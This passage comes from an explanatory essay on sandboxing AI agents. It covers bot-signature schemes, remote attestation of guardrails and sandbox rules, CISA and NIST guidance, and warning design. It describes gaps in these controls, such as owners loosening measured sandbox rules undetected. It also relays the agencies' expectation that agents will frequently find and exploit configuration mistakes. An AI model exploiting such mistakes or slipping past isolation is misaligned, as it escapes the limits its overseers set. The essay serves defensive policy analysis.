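None of the required fields describes the agent's sandbox. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) makes the related point that a verified agent can still do something the website's owner does not want. A signature could be indirect evidence of isolation if an operator ran all its agents in the same hosted sandbox and promised to sign only their requests, but the website would have to trust that promise. The method would be weaker for agents on users' own computers, where the operator doesn't control the settings.

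Websites also have less reason than browser makers to insist on isolation. Hilltop Mill loses little if the baker's agent leaks her passwords to a criminal, and it cares more about false orders and heavy traffic. According to Crawlbase, Cloudflare began accepting these signatures on 1 July 2025, the same day it started blocking AI crawlers by default and testing a way to charge them for access. Crawlbase sells crawling services, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the timing fits its view that the signatures are mainly a way to decide who gets in and who pays. If websites admitted only signers they recognised, people using agents from little-known developers would lose access, even if those agents were well isolated.

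### What remote attestation can show

A website could learn about an agent's sandbox if the agent's computer supplied evidence that its owner could not forge. Remote attestation is a way to produce such evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Suppose the baker's accounting service accepts only agents that run in a particular sandbox. The check could work like this:

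1. The agent's server loads the sandbox and the agent into the protected area, and the hardware computes a hash of the software, called a measurement.
2. The accounting service sends a random value, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random value with a key that nobody can extract from the chip.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the known value for that sandbox.
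5. If they match, the accounting service accepts the agent's requests.

The evidence also has to be tied to what the agent does. Otherwise a developer could run an approved copy for the check and use a different one for the work. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) solves this for guardrails, which are programs that screen an agent's inputs and outputs. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and passes everything to and from the developer's private agent. For each user input *x* and response *r*, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with

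> *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The user can confirm that this response came through the guardrail, while the agent's own code stays secret. A similar wrapper could enforce a sandbox's network rules.

This would establish that the agent ran behind a known program. How much the program allowed is a separate matter. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough, and that attestation has to cover its capabilities as well. One way is to include the sandbox's rules in the measurement:

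> measurement = Hash(sandbox program + rules)

The verifier can now detect any change to the rules, but still has to check whether the original rules were good. A rule file that allows three addresses and one that allows the whole internet both produce a valid measurement. If 10,000 companies write their own rules, somebody has to read up to 10,000 files, some of which will reveal the names of private systems. If the measurement leaves out the rules, an owner can loosen them without the verifier detecting it.

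A few standard rule sets would make this practical, because the verifier would need only one approved measurement for each combination of sandbox version and rule set. But the rule sets would have to suit enough tasks, and standard permissions face the same difficulty.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system designed for agents on supercomputers. It attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This provides more information about the agent than a hash of its software does, but its value depends on how well the limits are set.

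Refusing agents without attestation would exclude anyone whose computer lacks the necessary hardware. Many computers have a simpler security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, which can record how the machine started and how it is configured, according to *AI Identity* (2026). Large hosting companies could meet a stricter requirement much more easily than the baker with an old laptop.

### Government guidance

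In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarises it as advice to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports further Australian advice to isolate agents.

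In October, NIST (the US standards agency), NSA and CISA published more specific advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include giving an agent only the access its task requires, limiting its network connections to a strict allowlist where possible, and sending the traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies also advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently.

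All of this is voluntary, so the agencies cannot withhold anything from a company that ignores it. They could still provide an agreed definition of adequate isolation, which the other candidates lack. NIST plans sets of security controls, which it calls overlays, for single agents and for groups of agents, and published the concept in August 2025. By 20 October 2026, the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* had a draft outline only for predictive AI, a different use. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI since an executive order in September.) Once the overlays for agents exist, an employer or insurer could require them by name instead of writing its own.

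### Would people notice a warning today?

Chrome's developers held back their warnings until HTTPS was common, because people ignore warnings they see all the time. Isolation does not yet appear to be common enough. Staufer and colleagues found public documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for 9 of their 30 agents at the end of 2025. If people used all 30 equally and saw a warning whenever they started one of the others, the number of warnings in 100 sessions would be

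> 100 × (1 − 9/30) = 70

That is close to the 68 warnings per 100 pages that Chrome's users would have seen in December 2014. The true figure for agents could be well below 70, because the researchers read documents and did not test the agents. Developers had published nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries in the index, and some agents probably had sandboxes that nobody had described. People also use some agents far more than others, and Microsoft's containers came later.

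Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* reports that 55 per cent of organisations surveyed could not isolate AI systems from the rest of their network, and 60 per cent could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Kiteworks sells data security products, and its isolation question covered all AI systems, so the 55 per cent figure is a rough guide at best.

Site owners could also remove Chrome's warning with a free certificate and lose nothing. An agent's user can often get a free sandbox, but the sandbox may stop the agent from doing its job. If users can remove a warning only by giving up their task, they will learn to click through it.

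A narrower warning might work sooner. Windows could warn people only when a known agent outside any container tries to open a file of saved passwords, just as Chrome's warnings began with pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. Few tasks require opening such a file, so the warning would be rare, and blocking the file usually wouldn't interfere with the user's task.

### A common minimum, or a box to tick

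The best argument for outside pressure is that it could give every agent a basic level of protection. A small developer who uses Execution Containers gets a boundary that Microsoft's engineers maintain, and customers don't have to judge a different sandbox for every product. Nvidia has built its agent software, OpenShell, on the same containers, so one fix to the containers could protect users of several products.

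But a sandbox that blocks very little would meet a requirement that an agent "runs in a sandbox", much as Cloudflare's Flexible mode met Chrome's requirement for HTTPS. The contained weather tool would meet it too, even though it can read the baker's documents and send them anywhere. A useful requirement has to specify limits, such as no access to saved passwords and no connection to addresses outside a list. Developers would object more to these limits, because they would stop some agents from working.

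Pressure could also entrench large companies. Microsoft sells Windows, its own agents, and the service that enforces employers' rules, and it chose the package format that its registry accepts. Google had similar power over HTTPS, but site owners could meet Chrome's requirement with a free certificate from a CA that Google did not own. Agent developers would similarly need published limits that several companies can implement and a free way to show compliance. Until they have both, a rule allowing only approved sandboxes would mostly favor companies big enough to get approval.
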